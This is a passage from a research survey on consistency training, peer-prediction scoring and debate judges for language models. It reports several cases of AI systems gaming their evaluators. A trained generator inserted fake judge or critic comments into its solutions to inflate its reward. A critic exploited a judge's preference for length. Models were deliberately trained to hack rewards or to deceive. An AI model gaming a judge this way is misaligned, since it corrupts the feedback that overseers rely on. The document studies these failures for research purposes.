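The increase in sycophancy seems to contradict Irpan and colleagues, who reduced it with the same two methods. Africa and Mani attribute the difference to the starting models. Irpan and colleagues began with ordinary models, whose answers to clean prompts were mostly free of sycophancy, whereas Africa and Mani's models often gave sycophantic answers even to those prompts. The implementations also differed. According to their appendix, Africa and Mani recomputed the clean target with the current model at each step and stopped its gradient,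 so the target could drift during training.

The other five methods train on new answers from the model, and some generate several candidates and keep the highest-scoring one. Africa and Mani derive a condition for when this selection makes a fault worse. Let η(s) be the probability that an answer with score s shows the fault. If η never falls as the score rises, choosing the best of k independent answers makes the fault at least as common as it would be without selection, and increasing k never makes it less common. If η never rises with the score, selection has the opposite effect.

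Suppose half the answers get a high score, and 60% of the high-scoring answers and 40% of the low-scoring ones are faulty. A single random answer is then faulty half the time. If we choose the highest-scoring of three random answers, the chosen answer has a high score in seven cases out of eight, so it is faulty 57.5% of the time (7/8 × 60% + 1/8 × 40%). Adding more candidates moves this figure towards 60%, but not above it. The variation in η therefore limits the effect of selection.

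In the experiments, η varied little. For one method applied to a 70-billion-parameter reward hacker, it ranged from 47% to 56% across score levels, and most other combinations gave similarly flat curves. Changes of 20 points or more must therefore have another cause. When Africa and Mani varied the number of answers, k, from 1 to 16 with a smaller reward hacker, a single answer, which leaves nothing to select, worked at least as well as most larger numbers. It reduced reward hacking by 22 points with one method and by 17 with another.

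They conclude that the main cause is distribution shift, meaning that the new training answers differ as a group from what the model would normally produce. They measure this shift as the average KL divergence between the two distributions of answers. Replacing up to half of the new answers with answers from the original, uncorrupted 8-billion-parameter model reduced reward hacking further. Using answers from a 70-billion-parameter model instead made the training less effective, even though that model is stronger.

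The evidence for distribution shift comes partly from ruling out other explanations, and Africa and Mani say that a full causal explanation is still missing. Distribution shift also explains sycophancy less well, because sycophancy changed little in their control experiment without selection. Sycophancy rose on average by 4.2 points when the model chose its most confident answer and by 7.8 when it revised its own draft. The selection condition does not cover revision, because revision generates a new answer instead of choosing between candidates.

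Consistency training also affected behaviour it did not target. On a benchmark of harmful requests, the misbehaving models' average compliance score rose from 0.003 to 0.113 after consistency training, with increases in 489 of 494 runs. A developer who checked only the fault the training was meant to remove would have missed this change.

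## Agreement beyond chance: peer prediction and corrected scores

Economists and computer scientists have studied a version of collapse in which people, not models, earn rewards for matching answers. One remedy is to subtract the agreement between answers to different questions from the agreement between answers to the same question. A constant answer then earns nothing, and the designer needs neither an answer key nor a reference model.

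### Paying for reports nobody can check

In a large online course, students may grade each other's essays because there are too few teachers. Peer prediction rewards these graders, with money or course credit, based on how their reports compare with those of other graders. *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues, 2016) assumes that a grader who makes an effort forms an opinion, called a signal, and then decides what to report. The designer of the reward scheme wants graders to earn the most when they make an effort and report their signals honestly.

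The simplest scheme gives a score of 1 when two reports match and 0 when they differ. Suppose two graders both think "pass" on 40% of essays and both think "fail" on 30%. They disagree on the remaining 30%, half the time in each direction. If both report honestly, each scores 0.7 per essay on average. Honesty is an equilibrium, meaning neither grader gains by being the only one to change strategy. For example, when one grader thinks "fail", the other agrees two times in three, so reporting "pass" instead would lower the first grader's expected score.

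But the graders could also report "pass" every time without reading the essays. Both would then earn 1 on every essay, and neither would gain by switching to honest grading. This is the game-theoretic form of collapse, an uninformative equilibrium in which the reports do not depend on the signals.

Adjusting the payments for a single question does not solve the problem. Shnayder and colleagues cite a 2005 result by Jurca and Faltings that when two people answer one yes/no question and report nothing else, any payment scheme that makes honesty an equilibrium also has an uninformative equilibrium that pays more.

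Experiments differ on how often people fall into such equilibria. People have to coordinate on the constant answer, but a judge uses the same parameters to read both paraphrases, so one parameter change can shift both answers together.

### Subtracting agreement on different questions

In 2013 Dasgupta and Ghosh found a way to remove the advantage of the constant answer by asking each person several questions. Two people earn 1 if they match on a question they share. They lose 1 if the first person's report on a second question matches the other's report on a third. Neither knows in advance which questions will serve which purpose. The average payment is

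score = P(match on the same question) − P(match on different questions).

In the essay example, each grader thinks "pass" 55% of the time, so honest reports on different essays match with probability 0.55² + 0.45² = 0.505. Honest graders earn 0.7 − 0.505 = 0.195, and graders who always report "pass" earn 1 − 1 = 0.

The two reports can be a debate judge's answers to two paraphrases of the same question. The table gives the average scores over many questions.

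| Judge | Match on the same question | Match on different questions | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always "yes" | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Always "it depends" | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Tosses a coin each time | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| "Yes" half the time, agrees with itself 90% of the time | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| "Yes" to 20% of questions, always agrees with itself | 1 | 0.68 | 0.32 |

The score is closely related to the variance formula for the consistency loss. If "yes" counts as 1 and "no" as 0, two answers differ exactly when their squared difference is 1. The judge therefore disagrees with itself on different questions at a rate of twice the total variance, and on the same question at a rate of twice the variance within questions. The difference between these rates is

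score = 2 × (variance between questions).

This is the part of the variance that the consistency loss leaves out.

The judge in the last row of the table never contradicts itself, yet it scores lower than the judge that contradicts itself 10% of the time, because its answers vary less between questions. A yes/no judge can reach the maximum of 0.5 only by saying "yes" to half the questions. If most proposals deserve rejection, training on this score can therefore create errors, as a balance requirement does.

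*Mutual Evaluation and Supervision without Peers* (2026) studies a similar arrangement that replaces the other person's report with a second answer from the same worker. The mechanism compares repeated answers to one task with answers to new tasks. It is justified on the grounds that two reports on a task cannot share more information than one of them contains about the task. A high score is therefore evidence that the answers depend on the question, but weaker evidence that they are correct, because a judge can repeat the same mistake in both wordings.

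### Cohen's kappa

Cohen's kappa, a standard statistic for agreement between two raters, makes the same subtraction and then divides by the largest value the result could take:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Chance agreement is how often the raters would match if each answered at random but said "yes" as often as they usually do. For the balanced judge that agrees with itself 90% of the time, chance agreement is 0.5, so κ = (0.9 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.8.

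Suppose two judges each say "yes" 95% of the time, independently of each other and of the question. They agree on 0.95² + 0.05² = 90.5% of questions, slightly more than the balanced judge agrees with itself. But all of their agreement is due to chance, so κ is 0.

The division makes kappa less suitable as a reward. A judge that answers "yes" to 999 questions and "no" to one, in every wording, has a kappa of 1, although it has almost collapsed. Its Dasgupta–Ghosh score is only about 0.002. For a judge that always answers "yes", kappa is 0/0, which is undefined, so the developer has to decide how to score it.

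Kappa can also be low despite high agreement when one answer is much more common than the other. If two sets of answers agree 94% of the time, kappa is 0.88 when half the answers are "yes" but only 0.37 when 95% are. *Flip-Flop Consistency* (2025), which trains language models to answer alike under different prompts, reports raw agreement instead of kappa because of this problem. The paper also reports a label-based measure of correctness, since a collapsed model could have high raw agreement too.

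### What the theorems guarantee

Shnayder and colleagues prove that the Dasgupta–Ghosh rule works for yes/no questions whenever the two people's signals are positively correlated. Both people then earn more by reporting honestly than by any other pair of strategies, except that if both always swap "yes" and "no", they earn just as much. Kong and Schoenebeck's *An Information Theoretic Framework For Designing Information Elicitation Mechanisms That Reward Truth-telling* (2016) shows that this limit is general. Without prior knowledge of how signals are distributed, no scheme that makes honesty an equilibrium can reward it more than a consistent relabelling of the answers. A judge that reversed every verdict would therefore keep its full reward.

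Questions with more than two answers need a stronger condition. Receiving one signal must make a person think the other person is less likely to have received any different signal. Essay grades from 1 to 5 violate this, because a grader who thinks an essay deserves a 1 has more reason to expect a 2 from another grader. Both graders can then gain by reporting 1 for every essay they would honestly grade 1 or 2. Shnayder and colleagues checked 325,523 assessments of 104 questions from online courses. The condition held for about a third of the questions with three grades and for none of those with more. Scores from a debate judge that rates speeches on a scale would probably violate it too.

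Their solution, the Correlated Agreement mechanism, counts two grades as a match whenever they occur together more often than chance predicts. Honest graders' expected score then includes every positive correlation between their signals, and no strategy based on the same signals can score higher. A grader who ignores the essays scores zero on average. Some dishonest strategies can score as well as honesty, but only if they use the signals.

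Kong and Schoenebeck reach a similar result by paying people for the mutual information between their reports, the quantity that InfoNCE bounds from below. Randomising, merging or discarding parts of a signal cannot increase the information it shares with someone else's report. So if the scheme can measure that information, honesty is a best strategy whatever the others do. Their proof assumes a very large number of similar questions.

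*Sample Complexity of Peer Prediction* (Aznag, Bowers and colleagues, 2026) studies how many questions are needed for a payment whose average exactly equals a chosen measure of information. With a fixed set of three or fewer yes/no questions, the only such payment is always zero on average. With four or five, the only measure that works, apart from rescaling, uses the determinant of the table of joint answers. If a and d are the frequencies of "yes, yes" and "no, no", and b and c are those of the two kinds of disagreement, the determinant is ad − bc. For the balanced judge it is 0.45² − 0.05² = 0.2, half its Dasgupta–Ghosh score, and for a constant judge it is 0. *Limits of Finite-Sample Dependence Measures under Data Processing Inequality* (2026) extends the four-question minimum to questions with n possible answers, where at least 2n questions are needed. Dasgupta and Ghosh's method works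 with three yes/no questions because it assumes that honest answers are positively correlated.

These guarantees assume that the questions are alike, so that only the signals distinguish one from another, and that each person applies the same strategy to all of them. Shnayder and colleagues show that, for payments like theirs, the second assumption is unnecessary if the questions are alike and arrive in random order. Two people who vary their strategies then cannot coordinate the changes, so on average they earn the same as if each had used a fixed mixture of strategies.

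In practice, a student may receive all the essays at once and choose the grades together. *Joint-task truthfulness of the DMI mechanism* (2026) examines this case for determinant payments. Honesty is still an equilibrium, but it is no longer guaranteed to pay more than every uninformative strategy. This result would matter for a judge that answered a batch of questions in one prompt.

### A judge that decides by topic

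The topic rule from the earlier example, which answers "yes" on transport and "no" on medicine, always agrees with itself across paraphrases. If each topic supplies half the questions, its answers to two random questions match half the time, so its score is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. An honest judge that weighs the arguments and agrees with itself 90% of the time scores lower, at 0.4. The other measures give the same ranking.

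| Measure | Honest judge | Topic rule |
|---|---|---|
| Dasgupta–Ghosh score | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.8 | 1 |
| Mutual information between the two answers | 0.53 bits | 1 bit |

This example breaks the assumption that the questions are alike. Both wordings show the topic, so the judge can use one strategy for transport and another for medicine, and apply the same one to both readings of a question. If the topic were hidden, the judge could only mix the two strategies at random, and its score would be zero. The proof based on mutual information doesn't exclude the topic rule either, because it covers only strategies that process the intended signal. The topic is a different signal, and the judge reads it more reliably than it reads the merits.

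Shnayder and colleagues call such features unintended signals and say the problem seems pervasive. A grader could judge essays by their length or average number of syllables per word, and an image labeller could go by the colour of the top-left pixel. They show that honest reporting is safe if reporting the intended signal can score higher than reporting any alternative. With yes/no verdicts, every perfectly repeatable rule that splits the questions in half gets the maximum score of 0.5. An honest judge can match that score only if the judge never contradicts itself and its verdicts are evenly balanced, which is unlikely on contested questions.

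The designer could choose the different questions from the same topic, and the topic rule would then earn 1 − 1 = 0. But questions within a topic differ in other ways, such as whether they propose a ban or a subsidy, and the judge could use those differences instead. Contrasts within a single question, such as a claim and its negation, would leave fewer irrelevant differences to exploit. Shnayder and colleagues also mention a proposal to check a random share of reports against the truth, which requires questions with known answers.

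### Kappa as a guard against collapse

Zhou, He and colleagues (2022), in *Prompt Consistency for Zero-Shot Task Generalization*, used chance-corrected agreement to decide when to stop training. They trained T0, a three-billion-parameter language model, to give the same answer when different prompts presented the same example. The loss pushed the model's prediction under one prompt to match its prediction under another, with no gradient passing through the target prediction. The model still collapsed on almost all of the 11 datasets when they trained all its parameters. This is consistent with SimSiam, where stopping the gradient does not prevent collapse unless the model also has a predictor.

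Zhou and colleagues added two safeguards. They trained only a small adapter, which made collapse less common, and they used Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two sets of answers, to choose which saved copy of the model to keep. With K prompts and N examples, let n_ij be the number of prompts that give answer j on example i. Then

P = average over i of Σ_j n_ij(n_ij − 1) / [K(K − 1)],

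P_e = Σ_j q_j², and κ = (P − P_e)/(1 − P_e),

where q_j is the overall share of answer j. P is the chance that two prompts agree on an example. It reaches 1 under collapse, but so does P_e. In their experiments kappa fell steadily whenever the model collapsed, so they kept the copy from just before the fall.

The table shows accuracy on three of the datasets. The task in RTE is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, in COPA to choose the more likely cause or effect of an event, and in WSC to identify what a pronoun refers to.

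| Version | RTE | COPA | WSC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 64.6% | 78.0% | 69.2% |
| All parameters trained | 59.6% | 54.0% | 36.5% |
| All parameters trained, copy chosen by kappa | 75.8% | 80.0% | 71.2% |
| Adapter only | 54.0% | 82.7% | 36.5% |
| Adapter only, copy chosen by kappa | 75.2% | 82.7% | 58.3% |

Choosing the checkpoint by kappa prevented the failure on RTE, although Zhou and colleagues had tuned the training settings on labelled RTE examples. On WSC, the adapter raised kappa from 0.255 to 0.462 but lowered accuracy by 10.9 percentage points. The model had become more consistent, and its answers still varied between examples. An earlier checkpoint was more accurate than the original model, so a researcher with labels could have chosen a better place to stop. Kappa and accuracy moved in opposite directions on five of the 11 datasets, though on two of those five accuracy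 changed by little more than a percentage point.

Zhou and colleagues never trained the model to raise kappa. They used kappa to choose among a few saved copies of the model, so it only had to separate completely collapsed copies from the rest. Training directly on kappa would also reward any repeatable rule the optimiser could find, including one based on topic.

### Language models that score each other

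*Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) uses peer prediction itself as a reward. One model answers questions, and several others, built on different base models, report whether each answer is correct. The method needs at least four questions, which it divides into two sets. For each pair of reporting models, it makes a table of their joint reports in each set and rewards both with the product of the two tables' determinants. If a model always reports "correct", both determinants are zero, so its reward is zero.

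The method adjusts the probabilities of the reports without fine-tuning the models, and keeps those probabilities close to a reference policy that the theory assumes is truthful. The answering model then receives the majority report as feedback. Chen, Zhu and colleagues report accuracy more than 10% higher than existing methods on benchmarks with known answers. Different base models are less likely to share a mistake than two readings by one judge, but they can all see the topic of a question.

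Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, extend the idea to long written answers, which rarely match word for word. A small model, the expert, predicts one participant's answer with and without seeing another's. The participant whose answer the expert sees earns

log P(other answer | this answer) − log P(other answer).

An answer that gives the expert no information leaves the prediction unchanged, so it scores zero. When all the models have the same prior beliefs, honest reporting is an equilibrium that scores at least as high as any other.

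To test this, Qiu and colleagues first trained an eight-billion-parameter model on 50,000 deceptive answers. They then trained it to prefer high-scoring answers over low-scoring ones, using an expert with only 135 million parameters. This restored most of the lost accuracy and worked better than training on ratings from a seven-billion-parameter judge.

The theorems cover the case where one participant deceives and the others are honest. In one experiment with four participants, deceptive answers scored higher than honest ones when at least half the participants were deceptive. A smaller expert was more robust, but its results were mixed when three of the four deceived. If all the participants were copies of one faulty judge, there would be no honest answers to compare against.

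The correlation between the scores and accuracy also varied by subject, from 0.80 in mathematics to 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. Qiu and colleagues suspect that the method resists deception better in scientific subjects because the models' prior beliefs differ less there. Two honest judges of the car ban may weigh its benefits and drawbacks differently. If that makes their verdicts hard to predict from each other, both will earn low scores even though neither has hidden or ignored anything.

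## What paraphrases and swaps leave undetermined in a debate

A debate judge receives a question and a transcript, and it can ignore either one. Peer prediction scores compare answers to different questions, so they detect a judge that gives every question the same answer. They don't detect a judge that ignores the speeches and decides from the question alone, because its verdicts still vary between questions. Such a judge defeats the purpose of a debate, and paraphrases and swaps cannot rule it out either.

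### Trivial judges that pass the tests

Suppose a developer tests a judge on the car ban by paraphrasing the question, swapping the order and swapping the sides. The case for the ban still comes first after the side swap. The judge passes a test if it favours the same position before and after the change. In the table, the proposer is whichever debater defends the ban, and the critic is the one who attacks it.

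| How the judge decides | Paraphrase | Order swap | Side swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always A, the first speech | passes | fails | passes |
| Always a tie | passes | passes | passes |
| Always the proposer | passes | passes | passes |
| Always Debater 1 | passes | passes | fails |
| The longer speech | passes | passes | passes if the same side always writes more |
| From the question alone | passes | passes | passes |
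| By weighing the speeches | passes | passes | fails if the better case changes sides |

Rewording the question doesn't change the order, authorship or length of the speeches, so a judge that bases its verdict on any of these passes the paraphrase test. The order swap detects only a judge that always picks A. The side swap detects favouritism towards one debater, but a judge that works properly can also fail it.

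Real judges show signs of several of these rules. *BayesJudge* (2026) reports tests in which model judges compared summaries in both orders. Position affected Claude Haiku 4.5's choices on 908 pairs. It chose whichever summary came second both times on 794 of them and whichever came first both times on one, while the other 113 followed no clear pattern. Position made no difference on the remaining pairs, so the model did not always pick the second summary.

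A common remedy is to declare a tie whenever the verdicts from the two orders conflict. This turns a judge that always picks A into one that always declares a tie, which passes every test in the table. The remedy can also make better judges less accurate. *Judging the Judges* (2026) found that it raised Gemini Flash's accuracy by 4.7 percentage points overall, but lowered every model's accuracy by 3 to 13 points on deliberately misleading cases from the benchmark LLMBar, because it discarded correct verdicts.

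Ties also arise when a judge rates answers one at a time. In *Evaluating Judges as Evaluators* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025), judges scored ten answers to the same question on a scale of 1 to 5. The most lenient judges consistently gave all ten equally high scores.

Elasky and colleagues removed the critic, so that one model proposed an answer and defended it unopposed, a format called consultancy. The defence made judges more likely to agree with the proposer whether or not the answer was right.

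The evidence that judges prefer longer speeches is weaker. In Liu and colleagues' detective debates, making one side wordier moved human verdicts about 11 points towards that side, the largest of the four estimated effects. None of the four was statistically significant on its own, and the wordier speeches also contained an extra supporting reason, so length may not explain the whole shift.

### Why more swaps would not help

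Paraphrases, perturbations, order swaps and side swaps all preserve the meaning of the question, so a verdict that depends only on that meaning stays the same under any combination of them. Adding more transformations that preserve the question's meaning would not rule out such a verdict.

A strict side-swap requirement goes further and forces the judge to ignore the speeches. Let v(q, s, t) be the verdict on question q when the speech for the ban is s and the speech against it is t. In the first debate, Debater 1 writes s₁ and Debater 2 writes t₂. After the side swap, Debater 2 writes s₂ and Debater 1 writes t₁. Consistency requires

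v(q, s₁, t₂) = v(q, s₂, t₁).

The four speeches are separate texts. If the equation must hold for every set of speeches the debaters could write, any two transcripts on the same question must receive the same verdict, so v can depend only on q.

The variance formula leads to the same conclusion. When both debaters are copies of one model, the transcripts before and after a side swap are independent draws from the same distribution, so the expected squared difference between their verdicts is twice the variance of verdicts within a question. Using this difference as the loss treats every transcript on a question as equivalent, and a judge that minimised it would stop responding to how well each side argued.

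Side swaps are still a fair way to assign debaters to positions, since neither debater always gets the easier side, but they are a poor source of reward for the judge. Paraphrases and order swaps carry less risk because they leave the content of the speeches intact, and a judge can give the same verdict across them while still weighing the arguments.

### How far debates move a judge

Asking a judge for its opinion before it reads the debate directly measures its question-only verdict. Carro, Mester and colleagues did this with people and language models in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026). They chose ten scientific and technological topics unfamiliar to most people, such as mirror life, and wrote ten pairs of competing statements about each. Judges picked the statement they believed, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and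 picked again.

Debate raised the accuracy of human judges from 41.3% to 57.6%, so at least 16% of them changed their minds. GPT-5.2's accuracy also rose, from 84.85% to 90.40%. Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.26% to 78.95%, although that fall could be chance.

These figures also limit how many of GPT-5.2's verdicts can have changed. Each changed verdict was wrong either before or after the debate. About 15% were wrong before and about 10% after, so at most 25% changed. The same calculation for Claude Sonnet 4 gives at most 36%. Most verdicts therefore matched the question-only verdict, but this doesn't prove that the models ignored the speeches, because a judge whose first answer was right should keep it when the arguments support it.

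On the car ban, an experimenter could still count changed verdicts but could not tell which changes were improvements. The judge's prior beliefs may also matter more there. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) used subjective questions with a language model as judge, and reports that the judge's prior beliefs played a significant role, though it describes its method of measuring models' beliefs as relatively weak.

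### A reward that no speech can change

A question-only verdict also removes the debaters' reason to improve. Let V be 1 if the judge favours the ban and 0 if it opposes it, and let a debater earn 1 for winning and 0 for losing. Debater 1 earns V when it argues for the ban and 1 − V when it argues against it. Its average over the two debates is

[V + (1 − V)] / 2 = 1/2.

Debater 2 gets the same average, so each debater wins exactly half of its side-swapped debates, whatever it says. If the judge instead favours the ban with a fixed probability p, each debater still wins half on average, because its expected number of wins over the two debates is p + (1 − p) = 1.

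The problem is that every speech a debater could write for a given side earns the same reward. If the judge favours the ban and the debater samples eight speeches for it, all eight earn 1. None differs from the average, so the update contains no information about which speech was best. The even split of wins is not itself a problem, since two equally good debaters would also win half their debates before an attentive judge.

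Some training methods compare each reward with the average over all debates, here one half, instead of the average for the same question and side. Each speech for the ban then scores +1/2 and each speech against it scores −1/2. Training makes the debater more likely to repeat what it said for the favoured side and less likely to repeat what it said for the other. Averaged over all the speeches it could have written, these changes cancel exactly, because the speeches' probabilities must add up to 1. In a finite sample they cancel only roughly, so the debater drifts at random.

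The signal is weak even when the verdict still depends slightly on the speeches. *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models* (2023) proves that the expected update from an input is close to zero if the standard deviation of its reward is small. If a judge favours the ban after 99 speeches out of 100, the standard deviation is 0.10, compared with 0.50 if its verdicts split evenly. Optimisers that rescale each update do not solve this, because they rescale the whole batch together, so questions with more varied rewards still dominate it.

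When a judge decides from the question alone, any other terms in the reward still affect what debaters learn. If the developer also penalises long speeches, for example, the debaters will learn only to be brief.

Among the other trivial judges, one that always calls a tie also gives every speech the same reward. One that always picks A rewards debaters for their place in the transcript, which they do not control. One that picks the longer speech gives debaters a usable signal, and they learn to write more.

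The result also depends on the experimenter assigning the positions. If debaters can choose which answer to defend, a judge that decides from the question alone rewards them for choosing the answer it already favours. This gives them a strong incentive to learn the judge's opinions and no incentive to argue well.

### Why an ideal debate would look the same

One might object that a perfect debate should also produce one verdict per question, so a judge should not be penalized for reaching the same conclusion every time. If Irving et al. are right that lies are harder to defend than to refute, the same position would win before and after two excellent debaters swap sides, and each debater would win exactly half of its debates.

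The objection is correct about the verdicts on those debates. The verdicts of an ideal debate and a question-only judge differ only when the arguments change. Suppose the case for the ban is stronger, but Debater 1 argues for it without the evidence on asthma. A judge that weighs the speeches may now find against it. If so, Debater 1 would lose both of its debates, and its average reward would fall from one half to zero. Training would then push it to put the evidence back. A question-only judge would still give it an average reward of one half.

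The lack of a learning signal is therefore harmless in the ideal case, because it appears only once the debaters have nothing left to improve and ends as soon as one of them argues badly. If the verdict depends only on the question, the debaters have no learning signal from the first step. In both cases, flip rates would be zero on debates between fully trained, equally skilled debaters. To tell the two cases apart, an experimenter has to change the arguments, for example by altering the transcript, and see whether the verdict changes.

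The objection is even weaker when the question is contested. Two good debates about the car ban could raise different considerations, such as disabled access in one and lost trade in the other. A judge might reasonably reach different conclusions in the two debates, and a side-swap reward would penalise the judge for doing so.

### Which model the training changes

Whether a judge can collapse depends on which parameters the training updates. A frozen judge cannot collapse, because it treats any given transcript the same way throughout training. But the debaters can learn to write transcripts that all get the same verdict, even though the judge could still tell other transcripts apart.

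A judge trained for consistency can collapse in the ways described for other language models. A judge trained to predict human verdicts has some protection, because a constant prediction scores badly whenever those verdicts vary.

When one network both argues and judges, every update that changes how it argues also changes the parameters it uses to judge, so its judging can change even if it is never rewarded for judging. A flip rate measured before training may therefore no longer be accurate for the judge that assigns rewards during training.

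### A model that judges its own moral arguments

In *Consistency Is Not Validity*, De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) trained a network of this kind on moral dilemmas. They started with a small Gemma 4 model and extracted dilemmas from four nineteenth-century novels, including *Les Misérables* and *Moby-Dick*. For 156 of them, a logic program confirmed that a person could fulfil either of two duties but not both. The model argued each dilemma from five ethical perspectives, such as utilitarianism and care ethics, which gave 780 prompts.

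For each prompt, the model wrote eight arguments and then compared every pair in both orders, 56 comparisons in all. If its preference changed with the order, the pair counted as a tie. A statistical model converted the results into a strength s for each argument, and the reward was

r = s − 0.30 × (length − average length) / (standard deviation of length),

with the average and standard deviation taken over the eight arguments. The reward is for argument quality as the model judges it. Consistency enters only through the rule about ties, and nothing rewards the model for judging consistently.

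If the judge collapsed and called every comparison a tie, all eight strengths in the formula would be equal. Only the length penalty would then distinguish the arguments, so the model would learn to write shorter ones.

De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues tested the model before and after training on benchmarks it had not trained on.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Verdicts on ambiguous dilemmas that flip with the order of the options | 14.3% | 6.6% |
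| Sides with the narrator, whichever party tells the story | 45.3% | 44.0% |
| Accepts the user's framing of a problem | 5.2% | 7.5% |
| Picks the correct moral of a fable | 56.5% | 53.4% |
| As a judge of arguments, flips with their order | 29.9% | 38.5% |
| As a judge of arguments, declares a tie | 3.6% | 8.8% |

The model became less than half as likely to change its verdict when the options changed places, yet its moral judgment did not improve on any of the three measures of validity. The sycophancy results are especially relevant to debate. When the model was given accounts of the same conflict from each party's point of view, it agreed with whoever was speaking in more than 40% of cases. Swapping the order of the options would never reveal this sycophancy, much as it doesn't reveal a judge that always sides with the proposer.

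This experiment shows that consistency can improve without validity, but it does not show a model collapsing by ignoring its input. After training, the model recognised 19.1% of the ambiguous dilemmas as ambiguous, up from 16.0%. It still chose the right moral for over half the fables, whereas guessing among the five options would get a fifth right.

Its performance as a judge moved in the opposite direction from its own verdicts. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues gave it 15,000 pairs of arguments written by people, in both orders. After training, the share of pairs without a stable winner rose from 33.5% to 47.3%. On the pairs it could decide both before and after training, its agreement with human ratings barely changed, from 82.4% to 82.2%. Because training counts flips as ties, a continued rise in pairs without a stable winner would lead towards a judge that always calls a tie, though the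 experiment stopped far short of that.

The researchers suggest, but have not tested, that a model rewarded for giving verdicts learns to reach one quickly, and that the user's premise is the easiest to use. They trained each version only once and never used a separate, fixed judge, so they cannot tell whether self-judging caused the changes. Two variants, one trained on synthetic dilemmas and one with a different treatment of the model's hidden reasoning, reproduced the gain in consistency but were more sycophantic.

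Putting just four randomly chosen examples in the original model's prompt also made it more consistent, without any training. Its flip rate fell to 4.3%, lower than the trained model's, so it would look better on flip rate alone. But it now accepted the user's framing in 81.4% of posts, and it called 103 of 587 clear-cut dilemmas irresolvable, compared with 5 without the examples.

The length penalty had a loophole too, because it was relative to the group average and did nothing when the whole group got longer. It removed nearly all of the advantage the judge gave longer arguments within each group of eight, but the arguments still grew from 780 to 1,078 words on average. A debate that penalised only the longer of two speeches would have the same loophole.

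### A frozen judge and an adversarial critic

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash model on competition-style mathematics problems. The judge was the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which was not updated during training. The model solved each problem as the generator, then argued as the critic that the solution was wrong. The judge voted eight times on whether the final answer was correct. The generator's reward was the share of votes in its favour, and the critic received the rest.

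In a comparison run, the judge saw only the generator's solution. The generator's reward kept rising while its accuracy peaked and then fell. It learned to insert text that imitated comments by the judge or a critic, and this text appeared in about 90% of solutions by 30% of the way through training and in almost all of them by 60%. The judge's replies shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. Since the judge's parameters were frozen, this change came entirely from the solutions it read.

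With the critic, accuracy on new problems peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without one, and stayed near its peak for much longer. Training on the true answers reached 77.3%, so the critic closed about 45% of the gap between training without a critic and training on the true answers. Kenton and colleagues consider the stability more important than the small gain in peak accuracy, because without an answer key a developer cannot tell when accuracy has peaked and training should stop.

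The benefit depended on a word limit for the critic. In preliminary runs without one, the critiques became much longer, and the critic won on almost all problems by exploiting the judge's preference for length. Limits of 50 to 150 words prevented this but left the critic less room to explain subtle errors.

A judge that nearly always sides with the critic would score very well on a label-free measure of consistency, because its verdict would rarely change if someone reworded the problem or asked it to vote again. The reward would carry little information, since the generator would earn close to 0 and the critic close to 1 whatever either of them wrote. The frozen judge did not collapse, but the debaters produced much the same result by changing what it read.

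The researchers also tried allowing draws in preliminary debates. These runs did no better than training without a critic, and some did worse.

Learning to exploit a judge seems to transfer to new problems more easily than mathematical skill does. When Kenton and colleagues trained on only a fifth of the problems, training on true answers generalised much less well to new problems, while the judge's reward fell only a little. They suggest that a judge's weaknesses vary less from question to question than the mathematics does. Training updates that favour a trick that works on every question would add up over a batch, as they do for shared errors in majority-vote training.

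### Why the researchers track the Matthews correlation

Accuracy can hide a judge that always gives the same verdict. If 70% of solutions are correct, a judge that accepts all of them is right 70% of the time. Kenton and colleagues therefore measure the judge with the Matthews correlation coefficient, or MCC. Let TP be the number of correct solutions the judge accepts and TN the number of wrong ones it rejects. FP counts the wrong solutions it accepts and FN the correct ones it rejects. Then

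MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)].

The result is 1 for a perfect judge, −1 for one that is always wrong, and 0 if the verdicts are unrelated to the truth. If a judge always gives the same verdict, the formula gives 0/0, which researchers conventionally count as 0. The numerator is the determinant from peer prediction, applied to the judge's verdicts and the true answers rather than to two people's reports.

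Elasky and colleagues use macro-F1 for the same purpose, because accuracy would reward judges that default to one verdict. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 for correct solutions, 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN), and the F1 for wrong solutions, 2TN / (2TN + FP + FN). The table compares the measures on 1,000 imaginary solutions, 700 of them correct.

| Judge | Accuracy | Macro-F1 | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 70% | 0.41 | 0 |
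| Rejects everything | 30% | 0.23 | 0 |
| Accepts 70% at random | 58% | 0.50 | 0 |
| Accepts 690 correct and 290 wrong solutions | 70% | 0.44 | 0.06 |
| Right about 80% of each kind | 80% | 0.78 | 0.57 |

The judge that rejects only 20 solutions is as accurate as one that accepts everything, but its MCC of 0.06 means that its verdicts are barely correlated with correctness. MCC also falls when either player misleads the judge. A generator that passes off wrong answers as correct adds false positives, and a critic that discredits correct answers adds false negatives. Kenton and colleagues define reward hacking as a fall in the judge's MCC during training. In their results, MCC fell steadily without a critic and stayed stable for much longer with one.

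MCC needs the true answers, so nobody can compute it for the car ban. An experimenter could instead apply the formula to the judge's verdicts on two wordings of each question, but the resulting score would have the same weakness as kappa, and a judge that reads only the question could get a perfect 1.

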